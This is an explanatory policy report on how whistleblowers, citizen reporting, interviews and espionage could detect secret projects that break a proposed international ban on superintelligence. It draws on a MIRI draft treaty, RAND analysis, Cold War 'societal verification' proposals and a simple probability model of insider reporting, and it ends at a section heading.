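# Whistleblowers and Citizen Reporting as Ways to Detect Violations of a Superintelligence Ban

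## What a superintelligence ban forbids and why its inspectors would need informants

Superintelligence means AI that is substantially better than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, though several AI companies have made it their goal. Some researchers believe that no one yet knows how to give such a system goals that are safe for people, and that a system with the wrong goals could cause human extinction. They want states to agree not to build superintelligence until this problem is solved. Such an agreement is harder to police than most because, if one superintelligence anywhere puts everyone at risk, a single successful violation defeats it. Governments that comply will want to know whether their rivals are complying too. One way to find out is through reports from employees, suppliers or ordinary citizens who learn of a secret project.

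As of December 2026, no international ban on superintelligence is in force. A US bill reported in September would ban the technology permanently and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*), but it is only a bill and would bind only one country. The same week, world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls but asked for practical solutions. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, was still pressing governments to act.

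The example used here is therefore a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the full text, article by article, for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. Scher and colleagues say the political will for it does not exist yet.

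### What the draft forbids

The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors can do little with this definition because nobody can tell before training what a new system will be able to do. Scher and colleagues therefore regulate the computing power and ideas that go into AI. The draft treats any unauthorised development outside the limits as an attempt at superintelligence.

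The limits on computing power apply to training, the long computation that sets a model's internal numbers, or weights. Training is measured in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A training run above 10^24 FLOP is illegal. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP is legal only under monitoring. The developer must report it in advance, open the code and data to the verification body, use only approved techniques, and wait for written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. A run below 10^22 FLOP needs no approval. Further training of models that existed before the agreement has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP, because the weights of many strong models are already public and no one can recall them.

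DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the ceiling is below what developers had already used. MIRI's researchers wanted a margin for error, but they are open to changing the figures. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a sister version of the text from If Anyone Builds It, has the same thresholds and notes that many of its numbers are best guesses that need further study.

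The draft's limits on research are more unusual. They cover research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. They also cover work on training methods that would let developers spread a run over many sites outside inspectors' view, and work on better AI chips or better ways to make them. Applied work, such as AI for medical diagnosis, stays legal. A division of the verification body would decide which of the covered work may continue under monitoring and which must stop. Here, "restricted research" means only the work that must stop, however much computing it uses.

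Scher and colleagues concede that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they argue that the ceiling on computing power would not hold without a ban. Better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability by about three times a year. If that continued for five years, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 243 (3^5). An ability that takes 10^24 FLOP at the start would then take about 4 × 10^21 at the end, which is less than half the level at which anyone has to report a run. On the draft's assumptions, sixteen H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip) would need about two years for the first run and about three days for the second.

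### Where chip tracking stops working

The draft would police large training runs by tracking chips. Such a run needs thousands of specialised chips, and each state would have to move every cluster above 16 H100 equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared sites within 120 days. Inspectors there would use cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared work to check that nobody is training a forbidden model. Tracking of new chips would start at the factory. This part looks feasible because the supply chain is narrow. Nvidia designs most AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk by Scher (2025), puts the number of factories that matter at roughly three. Big data centres are also hard to hide. One H100 draws about as much power as a home, so a site with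 50,000 of them draws as much as a fair-sized town.

Small clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think it is easy to find a site with 100,000 chips and probably easy to find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that detection may become quite difficult below 100. Research often needs far fewer chips than that. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations behind two strong open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates from the original papers how much computing the experiments used. About half would have been possible with no more than 8 H100 equivalents. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) calls a cluster of that size "effectively undetectable", since Scher knows of no method that could reliably find them all. It is also half the size at which the draft requires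 a declaration. A team doing banned research on eight such chips would therefore break only the rules on research, and a register of chips does not record what research is done on them.

The size of this gap in practice is open to dispute. Barnett counted only published experiments, so failed attempts are missing, and many ideas that work in a small test fail in a large one. The requirements are also growing. If past trends hold, the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100 equivalents by 2028, a scale at which MIRI's researchers are merely unsure about detection. *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* gives a stronger reason for doubt. It attributes 91 percent of the efficiency gains at the scale of 2025's largest models to two innovations, both of which help mainly at large scale. One is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The other is a better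 rule for dividing computation between model size and training data. If the most important ideas show their value only in big runs, a violator with a handful of hidden chips could make only limited progress.

But Barnett estimates that the transformer's inventors worked with less than a tenth of the computing power of a single H100. So a small team can come up with such an idea, though it needs large-scale computing to learn how good the idea is. Researchers who were short of chips would presumably also learn to use them more efficiently. Chip tracking would therefore probably make a full secret superintelligence project much harder but do little to stop the research that prepares for one. The hardest case is a hidden data centre large enough to test ideas properly but small enough to escape notice. Scher names secret data centres as the most difficult challenge for verification.

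### Who might cheat

Scher has three kinds of violator in mind, and informants would be worth something different against each.

One possible violation is a covert state project, something like a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. The people who run it are good at security and may have a hidden data centre, and inspectors may not know that the project exists. In his 2025 talk, Scher described how such a project could start. The United States and China each hear that inspectors are coming to round up their chips, decide to "siphon a bit off to the side", and ask some of their best scientists to help. Somebody has to tell inspectors that the project exists and, ideally, where it is, before they can ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site.

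A known AI company is much easier to monitor. Scher's examples include OpenAI and DeepSeek, which have great expertise and generally obey the law. Under a ban they could go on selling access to existing models, and inspectors could put auditors in their offices, screen their code with AI tools and demand their records. An informant there would mainly help by revealing false records.

Some academics and other researchers with few resources may break the ban because they believe it is wrong. Scher expects any progress they make to be slow or to come from a new approach to AI that needs few chips. He guesses that criminal penalties would shrink the total effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, though he calls the guess speculative. A circle of people who carry on despite the penalties would be small, and its members would probably agree with one another,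 so it is unlikely to produce a whistleblower. But they may expose themselves, because people with a cause like to talk about it. Scher thinks some would publish their results or hold events.

### Four ways people give a project away

Whistleblowing is deliberate reporting by insiders, people who know about the project through their work. Insiders include researchers, managers, officials, data-centre staff and suppliers. Citizen reporting comes from members of the public, who have a legal right or duty to report violations. The physicist Joseph Rotblat proposed it for nuclear disarmament as part of what he called societal verification. In an interview, inspectors choose the person and ask the questions. National intelligence agencies carry out espionage by recruiting sources and intercepting communications.

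Whistleblowing, interviews and spying differ in intention and in whether they need the country's permission. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the US research organisation RAND, that a whistleblower means to reveal a violation, while a person in an interview may do so by accident, for example by contradicting a colleague. Inspectors can interview a country's researchers only if the country lets them in, whereas a spy needs no permission. Whistleblowing can also happen without permission, but a formal programme with regular meetings between staff and inspectors cannot.

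This report covers whistleblowing and citizen reporting, and compares them with interviews and espionage, which often draw on the same people. These categories overlap, since a routine interview lets an employee who already wants to talk do so without standing out. The MIRI draft also protects people who take their information to the verification body or to any state in the agreement. A Chinese engineer who went to the American embassy would therefore be a whistleblower under that text and very likely a spy to a Chinese prosecutor. An American who went to the Chinese embassy would be in the same position.

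### How much weight specialists put on insiders

Scher's 2026 paper lists 28 mechanisms for checking a ban on AI research, ordered by his informal sense of their benefits and drawbacks. Whistleblowers come first among the mechanisms for detecting covert projects. Scher judges that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering "would likely be the most effective methods" for this, and adds that whistleblower channels would be easy to set up and hard to use for repression. He remains uncertain about verification of a research ban as a whole.

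In MIRI's draft agreement, Scher and colleagues similarly expect whistleblowers to help most where foreign intelligence services can see least, such as inside military facilities. They also hope the possibility of being reported will deter some governments from violating the ban.

In a RAND report, Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three are technical (security features inside chips, taps on the traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters), and three depend on people (whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence). They think any one layer, fully developed, could verify compliance alone. Whistleblower programmes are simple and nearly ready to use, while the technical layers still need years of work or at least substantial progress. But Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear, because it depends on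 how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal they are. A government can choose a small team, vet it and keep it under surveillance.

These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because Scher ranks methods against each other, while Baker and colleagues ask whether a method can be relied on. The best available way to find a hidden project might still miss it more often than not. Scher offers his own judgement and the RAND team worked from published literature and 18 expert interviews, but neither verdict rests on a measured rate of detection.

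The RAND analysis also has a narrower scope. Baker and colleagues wrote about activities that use thousands of high-end chips for months, and projects of that size have typically involved hundreds of people. They doubt that methods based on people would be robust for small-scale use of powerful models, because so few people need to take part. Informants may therefore also miss the cases that are too small for chip tracking. One exception is a training run spread over thousands of ordinary computers. Chip-based methods would fail to detect it, but it would probably need many accomplices, some of whom might talk.

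So the number of people matters more than the number of chips, and AI may reduce the number of people a project needs. AI companies are automating their own engineering and research. Scher warns that once AI systems can do this research unaided, a secret project will need computing power but hardly any experts. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain even then, including the project's leaders and the staff who build and maintain its data centres. Potential informants would then more likely be data-centre workers, such as electricians, than scientists.

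## Citizen reporting in plans for nuclear disarmament

Arms control experts faced a similar problem in the 1950s. Inspectors can watch a weapons factory they know about, but they cannot search every building in a large country for one the government has hidden. In a 1956 memorandum, Lewis Bohn of RAND proposed that inspectors look for people who know about a hidden factory as well as for the factory itself, since somebody has to build and run it. He developed the idea in a 1961 book chapter. RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) described this approach as seeking violations "in people, not in places".

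Seymour Melman, who taught industrial engineering at Columbia University, came to the same idea independently and called it "inspection by the people". In *Inspection for Disarmament*, Melman (1958) estimated that a country would need 200 to 400 large missiles to devastate a major power, and that building them would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years. Thousands of people in many trades would have to take part, and a single defector could reveal the effort.

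Under Melman's plan, the disarmament agreement would require citizens to report violations to an international inspectorate. The inspectorate would have guaranteed radio and television time and newspaper space in each country to explain why the agreement mattered and what signs of secret production to look for. People would send in reports by ordinary post, and inspectors would regularly mail themselves test letters from around the country, so that a missing letter would warn them of tampering. Anyone who reported would automatically have the inspectorate's protection, possibly including help to move abroad.

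The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn included a similar duty in *World Peace through World Law*, their plan for a revised United Nations Charter. Under the article, which Rotblat (1993) quotes in *Societal Verification*, any person with information about a violation "shall immediately report" it to a UN inspection service, and no nation may penalise them for doing so. The article also provides for asylum and rewards.

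Bohn wanted to go further and require every government in the agreement to pass a law that banned violations of it and punished anyone who kept a violation secret from the inspectors. Governments would also have to publicise the law, and failing to do so would itself count as a major violation. An engineer who kept quiet about a hidden missile plant would be committing a crime, whereas state secrets laws usually make it a crime to reveal one.

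In the law journal article *Arms Control Procedure*, Portnoy (1971) doubted that such a law would achieve much. A government that cheats gives its citizens two contradictory orders, and Portnoy expected most people in that position to do nothing, especially if changed circumstances seemed to justify the violation. Portnoy thought citizens' willingness to report would be the hardest of four conditions to meet. The other three were a secure way to report, a public able to recognise a violation, and an authority able to check the reports.

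Portnoy also pointed out that laboratory staff know about a weapon while they are still designing it, whereas satellites and instruments mostly detect weapons at the testing or deployment stage. If AI research were banned, insiders could likewise report violations that a chip register misses.

Politicians and scholars had almost entirely dropped the idea by the time Portnoy wrote. Bansak (2012) attributes this to the worsening Cold War and the arrival of reconnaissance satellites, which drew attention back to physical objects.

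### Rotblat's argument

Joseph Rotblat revived the idea in a 1992 article and the 1993 chapter. He was a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the Pugwash movement of scientists against nuclear weapons. With the Cold War over, he thought a treaty to eliminate the weapons had become a realistic goal.

Rotblat accepted that inspections and satellites were good enough to police a treaty that cut nuclear arsenals to a few per cent of their size. He expected the techniques to improve, especially if weapon designers worked on them, but did not think they would ever catch every violation. For other weapons, a verification system that works 90 to 95 per cent of the time is generally acceptable. But in a world that had given up nuclear weapons, a state that hid even a few could blackmail everyone else, so verification would have to be nearly perfect, and technology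 alone cannot achieve that.

Rotblat proposed relying on a state's own population to help detect violations. Hiding an arsenal or building a new one takes many people with specialised skills, so a government that tried it would run a considerable risk that one of them would report it before the weapons were of any use. Rotblat also thought people would be readier to report a bomb than other weapons, because they associate nuclear war with the end of civilisation. He concluded that the treaty should make reporting a right and a civic duty, and should require every member state to put both into its national law. Telling an international body about a secret weapons plant would then no longer be treason.

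The point about error applies equally to a superintelligence ban, but the point about numbers is weaker, even for bombs. Portnoy had observed that thousands of people would know if either superpower built enough extra missiles to tip the balance when each side already had more than a thousand. By contrast, a small group of scientists and politicians might break a ban on all nuclear arms by putting together three or four warheads that fit in suitcases. A total ban, which most needs informants, may therefore also be the treaty that takes the fewest people to violate.

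Portnoy's plotters would presumably need existing plutonium or enriched uranium, since producing it takes large plants and many workers. The early days of a treaty are therefore the most dangerous. Melman had asked three "evasion teams" to plan ways of cheating, and one judged that hiding existing weapons while disarmament was being phased in was the method most likely to work. Melman agreed. The equivalent under a superintelligence ban would be diverting chips before inspectors arrive.

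Rotblat also proposed that scientists and engineers keep watch on their own professions. Special organisations would keep a register of people with the relevant skills and note when they changed jobs or stopped publishing. The organisations would also look for university projects with no proper justification, projects that recruited more young scientists than their stated purpose required, and large purchases of certain equipment. Rotblat believed scientists could do this without seeming to spy on their colleagues.

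The register would work only if openness were normal in science. Under Rotblat's plan, weapons laboratories such as Livermore in California and Chelyabinsk in Russia would close or convert to civilian work, and the official secrecy around them would end. AI companies, however, keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons. A researcher who stops publishing may have joined one, so the register would be less informative unless a ban also made the industry more open.

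### The 1958 poll

Rotblat's evidence that people would report their own government was a March 1958 poll that William Evan, a Columbia sociologist, designed for Melman's book. George Gallup's polling institute and its affiliates interviewed people in five countries, and the newspaper *Yomiuri* ran the poll in Japan.

The first question was whether people favoured a worldwide organisation that would carry out regular inspections to make sure no nation made atom bombs, hydrogen bombs or missiles. The second was whether it should be each person's duty to report any secret attempt to make them. The last was whether people would report to the organisation's local office if they knew that someone in their country was secretly trying to make forbidden weapons. The table gives the percentage who answered in favour.

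| Country | People interviewed | Favour inspection | Favour a duty to report | Would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,610 | 70 | 73 | 80 |
| Great Britain | 1,000 | 72 | 54 | 50 |
| France | 287 | 85 | 74 | 63 |
| West Germany | 282 | 92 | 86 | 73 |
| India | 250 | 78 | 71 | 63 |
| Japan | 200 | 91 | 80 | 83 |

Evan had expected support to fall as the questions became more personal. It did in four countries, but in the United States it rose. Americans who explained their answers often said that people should obey the law.

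Evan also put the questions to 32 members of the Federation of American Scientists, which campaigned for international control of atomic weapons, and to 76 members of the American Legion, a patriotic veterans' organisation. Among the Legion members, 53 per cent favoured the inspections and 59 per cent said they would report a violation. Evan inferred that many people were thinking about peace or their legal duty rather than putting loyalty to the world above loyalty to their country. This is some support for making reporting a legal duty. But people who report because the law requires it might also obey a secrecy law that forbids reporting.

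Rotblat saw scientists and engineers as the key group for citizen reporting because 84 per cent of them said they would report a violation, against 69 per cent of everyone else. The sample included only 51 scientists and engineers, from six countries. The gap is too large to be due to chance alone, but willingness also varied between countries, from 50 per cent in Britain to 83 per cent in Japan. If most of the 51 were American or Japanese, their nationality would account for most of the gap.

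Rotblat's summary also makes the poll look better than it was. He wrote that men and women gave the same answers and that the samples matched each population by sex and age. Men and women answered almost alike in Britain and the United States, but in India 69 per cent of men and 44 per cent of women said they would report a violation. Only 61 of the 250 people interviewed in India were women, and 43 per cent of the Japanese sample were college graduates.

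The poll shows that, in six democracies at the height of the Cold War, most people did not reject the idea of reporting secret weapons to an international body. A Norwegian survey in 1964 also found overwhelming support. It is much less clear what the respondents would have done. The key question was about "someone" making forbidden weapons, and Portnoy pointed out that nobody knows how many people took that to include their own government. Some may have imagined a criminal gang. The question also did not mention any risk to the person reporting, such as losing a job or going to prison.

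Evan conceded that people probably do not hold strong opinions on such new and hypothetical questions, but he cited research that found the public tends to become more favourable to a law after it passes. Melman argued that even if only half of those in favour reported, inspectors would still have massive support. This would be reassuring if a violator recruited at random, but the poll did not measure how often people chosen for their loyalty would report.

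In all six countries, the more people worried about nuclear war, the more likely they were to say they would report a violation. If the same holds for superintelligence, the people working on a secret project could be among the least willing to report it, since many may have joined because they think the danger is small.

### Disloyalty, dictatorships and informers

Rotblat took seriously the charge that citizen reporting is disloyal. Children learn not to tell tales, trade unionists shun colleagues who inform on them, and states punish people who put humanity above national law. One of his examples was Mordechai Vanunu, whom Israel imprisoned for revealing its nuclear secrets.

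He replied that people's loyalties have grown over time from the family to the community and then to the nation. Each larger group takes precedence because it offers its members more security, but the smaller loyalties survive. Nuclear weapons threaten the whole species, so the next step is "loyalty to mankind". Rotblat thought scientists were already close to this loyalty because their work crosses borders, and that education could help everyone else develop it. He also expected the stigma to disappear once reporting had legal approval.

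This is a good argument that a person would be right to report, but weaker evidence that people would do so. In *The potential and pitfalls of societal verification*, a written debate between Ibrahim, Rajagopalan and Ibrahim, Rajagopalan, the Indian contributor, notes that many people in developing countries see arms control as an instrument of Western domination. They might see a compatriot who reports to an international agency as someone working for foreigners. A ban led by the United States and China would have a similar problem, because people in each country would be reporting to a body that the rival helped to run.

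Portnoy relied on a less demanding motive than loyalty to mankind. People might report a violation because they think the agreement serves their own country and keeps them safe. This requires governments to convince their citizens early on that the treaty is in the national interest. A government that has spent years making that case will also find it harder to explain to its own officials why it is now cheating.

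Citizen reporting is harder in dictatorships. Melman accepted that in the Soviet Union, where people could not safely criticise the government, inspectors might have to work almost entirely without the public's help. Portnoy cites more hopeful writers, who thought that autocracy would produce more informants than democracy does. He also recalls that in 1960 a scientist asked Nikita Khrushchev whether he would let the whole Soviet population report violations, and Khrushchev replied that he would sign such a proposal at any time. Nobody pursued the offer, so it is weak evidence of what the Soviet government would have allowed.

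Rotblat chose Iraq under Saddam Hussein as the difficult case and asked how likely an Iraqi would be to report work on a bomb. He answered that the question should be about a future in which nearly every state had joined the treaty. If Iraq refused to join, other states would assume it wanted nuclear weapons and impose sanctions and strict import controls. If it joined, it would have to accept monitoring offices on its territory, which would make reporting easier. Inspectors would need only a few genuine reports to start an investigation.

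The answer deals with the government's choice better than with the citizen's. An office in Baghdad would have given an engineer somewhere to report, but the secret police could have watched who went in. Portnoy replied that suppressing informants would itself be evidence of a violation, and that the international authority could carry out spot checks. These might deter open arrests. But Portnoy admitted that nothing could protect people from the fear of informal punishment, and that asylum is hard to guarantee when a hostile government controls the border. Rajagopalan thought that in some countries it might be irresponsible to encourage citizens to take part.

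A duty to report could also do harm in a country that was keeping its promises. People who could be punished for silence would have a reason to report colleagues on thin suspicion, and a government could use the same reporting habits and offices against its critics. Some early proposals came close to this. Melman passed on a suggestion that an international agency monitor political discussion in each country for signs that people were being prepared to accept cheating. Portnoy thought the Soviet tradition of citizens helping to enforce the law favoured the plan, and the works he cites on it describe volunteer police and "comrades' courts".

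Rotblat defended citizen reporting by arguing that it should come from a deeply felt moral obligation, with penalties for deliberately false reports. That is hard to reconcile with a legal duty to report. A right to report, with protection for those who use it, would avoid much of the danger, because nobody would have to inform on anyone. It would also lose any extra reports that Bohn's criminal penalty might produce, but if Portnoy is right that people facing two conflicting laws do nothing, the loss would be small.

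### How the meaning changed

Interest returned in the 2010s, mainly because of smartphones and social media. Rose Gottemoeller, then the US acting under secretary of state for arms control, took up Rotblat's term in speeches in 2012. One idea was to use the motion sensors in many phones and tablets together to detect the tremor of an illegal nuclear test. Another was for a government to invite its citizens to help prove it was hiding nothing. Gottemoeller warned of technical, legal and political barriers, including the difficulty of protecting people who took part.

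In Rotblat's plan, citizens report what their government wants to hide. A government that invites its citizens to help, by contrast, is choosing to be open, so inspectors would learn least from such invitations in the countries that worried them most.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, moved further from the original idea of citizen reporting. NTI's *Redefining Societal Verification* (2014) defined societal verification as a process by which states or international organisations use information that individuals and expert communities produce, such as social media posts and outside analysts' readings of satellite images. The working group, which included officials from the US State and Energy Departments, wanted tested procedures and excluded "the tasking of citizens to become whistleblowers or amateur spies". Gastelum's *Societal Verification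 for Nuclear Nonproliferation and Arms Control* likewise defines the term as the use of data produced by the public.

There were practical reasons for the change. States already had the data and could use it without a new treaty or citizens willing to risk prison. But public data mostly shows what is visible from outside, while Rotblat had wanted reports from people who knew what was going on inside.

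Al-Sayed (2022), in *Revisiting Societal Verification for Nuclear Non-proliferation and Arms Control*, objects to the change, arguing that some prominent projects have ended up serving American and Western interests and do little to reduce nuclear danger. Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian (2023), in *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century*, a report on a Princeton workshop, explain how this happens. Most analysts who study satellite images for signs of weapons work are in the United States and Western Europe. They tend to look at countries that the United States and its allies already worry about, and what they publish leads to more calls to investigate the same countries. The three write that, for an advocate of Rotblat's vision, the essential feature is that citizens hold their own governments to account.

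The criticism matters for a superintelligence ban because China would gain little assurance about American data centres if most outside analysts were Western and spent their time on Chinese ones. Reports by Americans on American projects would help correct this imbalance, provided Chinese citizens could also report on Chinese projects.

### What treaties have adopted

No arms control treaty in force appears to give citizens a right or a duty to report violations to an international body. There seems to be no published survey of every treaty, but Portnoy in 1971 and Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian in 2023 name none that adopted the idea. Rotblat was surprised that nobody had done this, and he wanted negotiators to put such a clause into every new treaty to find out whether states would accept it.

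When states negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017, Mian, Glaser and Tamara Patton proposed a "Rotblat clause" that would have set up societal verification and protected those who took part. The negotiators did not adopt it, and the treaty, in force since 2021, leaves verification to states and international organisations. Even with the clause, the treaty would not have covered people who work on existing arsenals, because no nuclear-armed state has joined.

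One part of Bohn's demand became normal practice. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires its members to make the activities it bans a crime under their own law, and the 2017 treaty also calls for criminal penalties. Neither treaty requires members to make it a crime to keep a violation secret from inspectors, so nobody knows how people would respond to a law against such secrecy.

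## How many people a secret project needs and how likely one is to talk

Developers of large AI models usually publish contributor lists, which show roughly how many people it takes to build such a model. Baker and colleagues report 287 contributors for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini.

These lists are only a loose guide to the size of a secret project. Some contributors prepared the model for public release, which a secret project could skip. The lists probably leave out most of the people who built and ran the data centres, whom a secret project would also need. A violator would also try hard to keep its team small, which a company has little reason to do.

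David Luan, who ran Amazon's AGI research lab, gave a lower figure. *Article IX*, the part of the sister treaty draft on verifying research restrictions, cites a 2025 interview in which he put the number of people worth entrusting with an enormous computing budget to build a leading model at "sub-150". He was estimating how many people are good enough, not how large a team would be. A project might manage with a few dozen of them, but it would also need support staff. Still, 150 is a reasonable figure for a very lean project.

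The pool of people with relevant skills is much larger. Scher's estimates range from thousands, counting only technical staff at the leading AI companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer and everyone at an AI chip company. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable overall estimate. A verification body could stay in touch with that many people, and *Article IX* would have inspectors interview former AI researchers and keep track of their jobs and whereabouts. A violator has to recruit from the same pool and cannot turn away many candidates before running out of good ones.

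Everyone the organisers approach is a possible informant, including the people who say no. Scher suggests making recruitment riskier through sting operations, in which investigators pretend to be hiring for a secret project to catch researchers willing to join. Researchers who had heard of these stings could not be sure whether an offer was real, so reporting it would be the safest response. Stings would work better against a private group than against a government, which can invite a scientist to a ministry and prove that the offer is genuine.

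### Who would know about which violation

A large staff helps inspectors only if its members know that something is wrong. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four questions. Did the developer produce its declared models and their outputs the way it says? Are the test results for those models true? Does the declared work account for everything that known data centres do? Is anyone hiding a data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips? They think whistleblowers could help with all four, but the likely witnesses differ for each. A ban on research adds a violation that their analysis does not cover, because banned research may use very few chips.

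| Violation | Likely witnesses | What a witness has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden data centre | Construction workers, electricians, operators, chip suppliers, project leaders | That the site is undeclared |
| Forbidden training in a declared data centre | Engineers running the training, managers who alter the records | What the chips are computing and what the developer declared |
| False test results | Staff who run the tests, managers who submit the results | That the submitted results differ from the real ones |
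| Banned research on a few chips | The researchers | That the work is on the banned list |

The hidden data centre has the most witnesses, and they need the least expertise. MIRI's draft requires every cluster above 16 H100 equivalents to be in a declared site, so an electrician who saw several thousand AI chips in a building that is not on the register of declared sites could recognise a violation without understanding AI. Workers would need a way to check whether a site is registered. Governments might resist publishing the full register because saboteurs could use it to find targets, but the verification body could answer questions about particular addresses.

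At the other extreme, research that uses only a few chips may be known only to the researchers. Even they may be unsure whether it is banned, since the draft leaves that decision to the verification body. A researcher who reported a colleague could easily be mistaken, and a colleague who was breaking the rules could honestly claim to be confused.

Keeping quiet is also easier than lying. Scher therefore suggests that companies known to be capable of forbidden work should regularly submit statements from at least five employees in different divisions, each declaring that no restricted research is under way or planned. If a company is cheating and each of the five independently has a 20 per cent chance of refusing to sign a false statement, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 per cent. The verification body should choose the signatories, because the company could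 pick five people who knew nothing about the violation and would sign in good faith.

### The chance that at least one person reports

A simple formula shows how the number of witnesses affects the chance of discovery. Let N be the number of people who know about the violation, and let p be the probability that any one of them reports it in a given year. One person stays silent for a year with probability 1 − p. If everyone decides independently, all N people stay silent for a year with probability (1 − p)^N, and for t years with probability (1 − p)^(N × t). The chance of at least one report is therefore

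1 − (1 − p)^(N × t).

A lean project of 150 people that lasts three years has 450 person-years in which someone could report it. If p, each person's yearly chance of reporting, is 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one report is about 36 per cent. If p is 1 in 100, it is about 99 per cent. The table gives the percentage chance of a report within three years for teams of different sizes. The team sizes for the three published models include every listed contributor, on the assumption that all of them would know the secret.

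| People who know | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | under 1 | 4 | 36 |
| 150 | 4 | 36 | 99 |
| 287 (GPT-4) | 8 | 58 | over 99 |
| 529 (Llama 3) | 15 | 80 | over 99 |
| 1,254 (Gemini) | 31 | 98 | over 99 |

The chance of at least one report depends mainly on the product of p, N and t, which is the expected number of reports. When the product is small, the chance is roughly equal to it. A 95 per cent chance requires a product of about 3. To reach that in a lean three-year project, about 1 person in 150 would have to be willing to report in any given year. In a team as big as Gemini's, 1 in 1,250 would be enough.

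A report three years into a project may also come too late if the aim is to stop the project before it produces anything dangerous, so the chance of a report in the first year matters more than the three-year figure. With 150 people, the first-year chance is 14 per cent if p is 1 in 1,000 and 78 per cent if p is 1 in 100. The first report would take between six and seven years on average at the lower value of p and about eight months at the higher one.

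The formula also assumes that any report leads to discovery, but inspectors may never receive a report, or may receive one that is too vague to act on. If only one report in five reaches inspectors and is specific enough to act on, p is effectively a fifth as large, and the lean project with p at 1 in 1,000 has a 9 per cent chance of discovery instead of 36.

### An estimate from exposed conspiracies

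Nobody has measured p for a secret AI project, and the best-known attempt to measure it for anything similar gives a very low number. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes asked whether enormous conspiracies, such as a faked Moon landing, could stay secret. Grimes estimated p from three real cases that insiders had exposed, using the number of people involved and the time the secret took to come out. The cases were the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance, which Edward Snowden revealed; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades; and unreliable forensic work at the FBI's laboratory.

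The lowest estimate of p was 4.09 in a million per person per year. Grimes used it to favor the imagined conspirators. Even so, a plot with hundreds of thousands of members would probably come out within a few years.

At the same rate, a secret AI project with 150 people would have about a 0.2 per cent chance of being reported by one of them within three years, and a team as large as Gemini's would have a 1.5 per cent chance. About 244,000 people would have to know about the project for the chance to reach 95 per cent.

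The estimate is too uncertain to settle the matter, and it could be too high or too low. The sample includes only three conspiracies, all of them exposed, so people may be even less likely to talk than Grimes estimated. But Grimes also counted everyone who might have known. For the surveillance programme, that meant the agency's whole staff of around 30,000, though most of them presumably didn't know what Snowden would reveal. If only one in thirty knew, the rate for that case would be thirty times higher.

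Grimes's method also counts only public exposure, so it misses people who reported a project without making it public. Peter Buxtun, a health service employee, complained to superiors about the Tuskegee study for years before going to a journalist, and the method counts those years as years without a leak. An international body that invited and investigated reports might have heard from someone like Buxtun much earlier. None of the three groups had such a body, and p would presumably rise if reporting were legal and paid.

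The plausible values of p therefore range from a few in a million to perhaps 1 in 100, so the risk of discovery for the same 150-person project could be anywhere from negligible to nearly certain. The formula is mainly useful for calculating how high p must be to give a particular chance of detection. To have an even chance of exposing a lean project within three years, inspectors need about 1 insider in 650 to come forward each year. That rate seems achievable in a random group of researchers, but the members of a secret project would not be chosen at random.

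### Why people in one project behave alike

The formula assumes that each person decides independently whether to talk. But the same government selects all of a project's members, tells them the same story about why the project is necessary and threatens them with the same punishment. If it does these things well, nobody talks, and if it does them badly, several people might.

Suppose that half of all secret projects are so well vetted that p is only 1 in 100,000, while in the other half it is 1 in 100. A project of 150 people that lasts three years has less than a 1 per cent chance of a report if it is well vetted and a 99 per cent chance if it is not, so the average is about 50 per cent. With 1,500 people the average rises only to 52 per cent, because the badly vetted projects would almost certainly be reported anyway and the well-vetted ones still have only a 4 per cent chance.

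Using the average value of p, about 1 in 200, would give a 90 per cent chance of a report for the smaller project and near certainty for the larger one. Both figures would be far too high. Under this formula, differences in p between projects always lower the overall chance of a report for a given average p.

Differences between people inside a project have the opposite effect and slightly raise the chance of a report. If all 150 people have a yearly p of 1 in 1,000, the chance of a report in three years is 36 per cent. If one person has a yearly p of 15 per cent and the others would never report, the average is the same but the chance is 39 per cent.

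Detection therefore depends mostly on whether a project includes someone like that, and its organisers will be looking for the same person. This makes headcounts such as 287 or 1,254 much less reassuring than they look in the table. They are good evidence that a careless project would leak, but a careful government may need to worry about only a few people.

### Vetting, secrecy and loyalty

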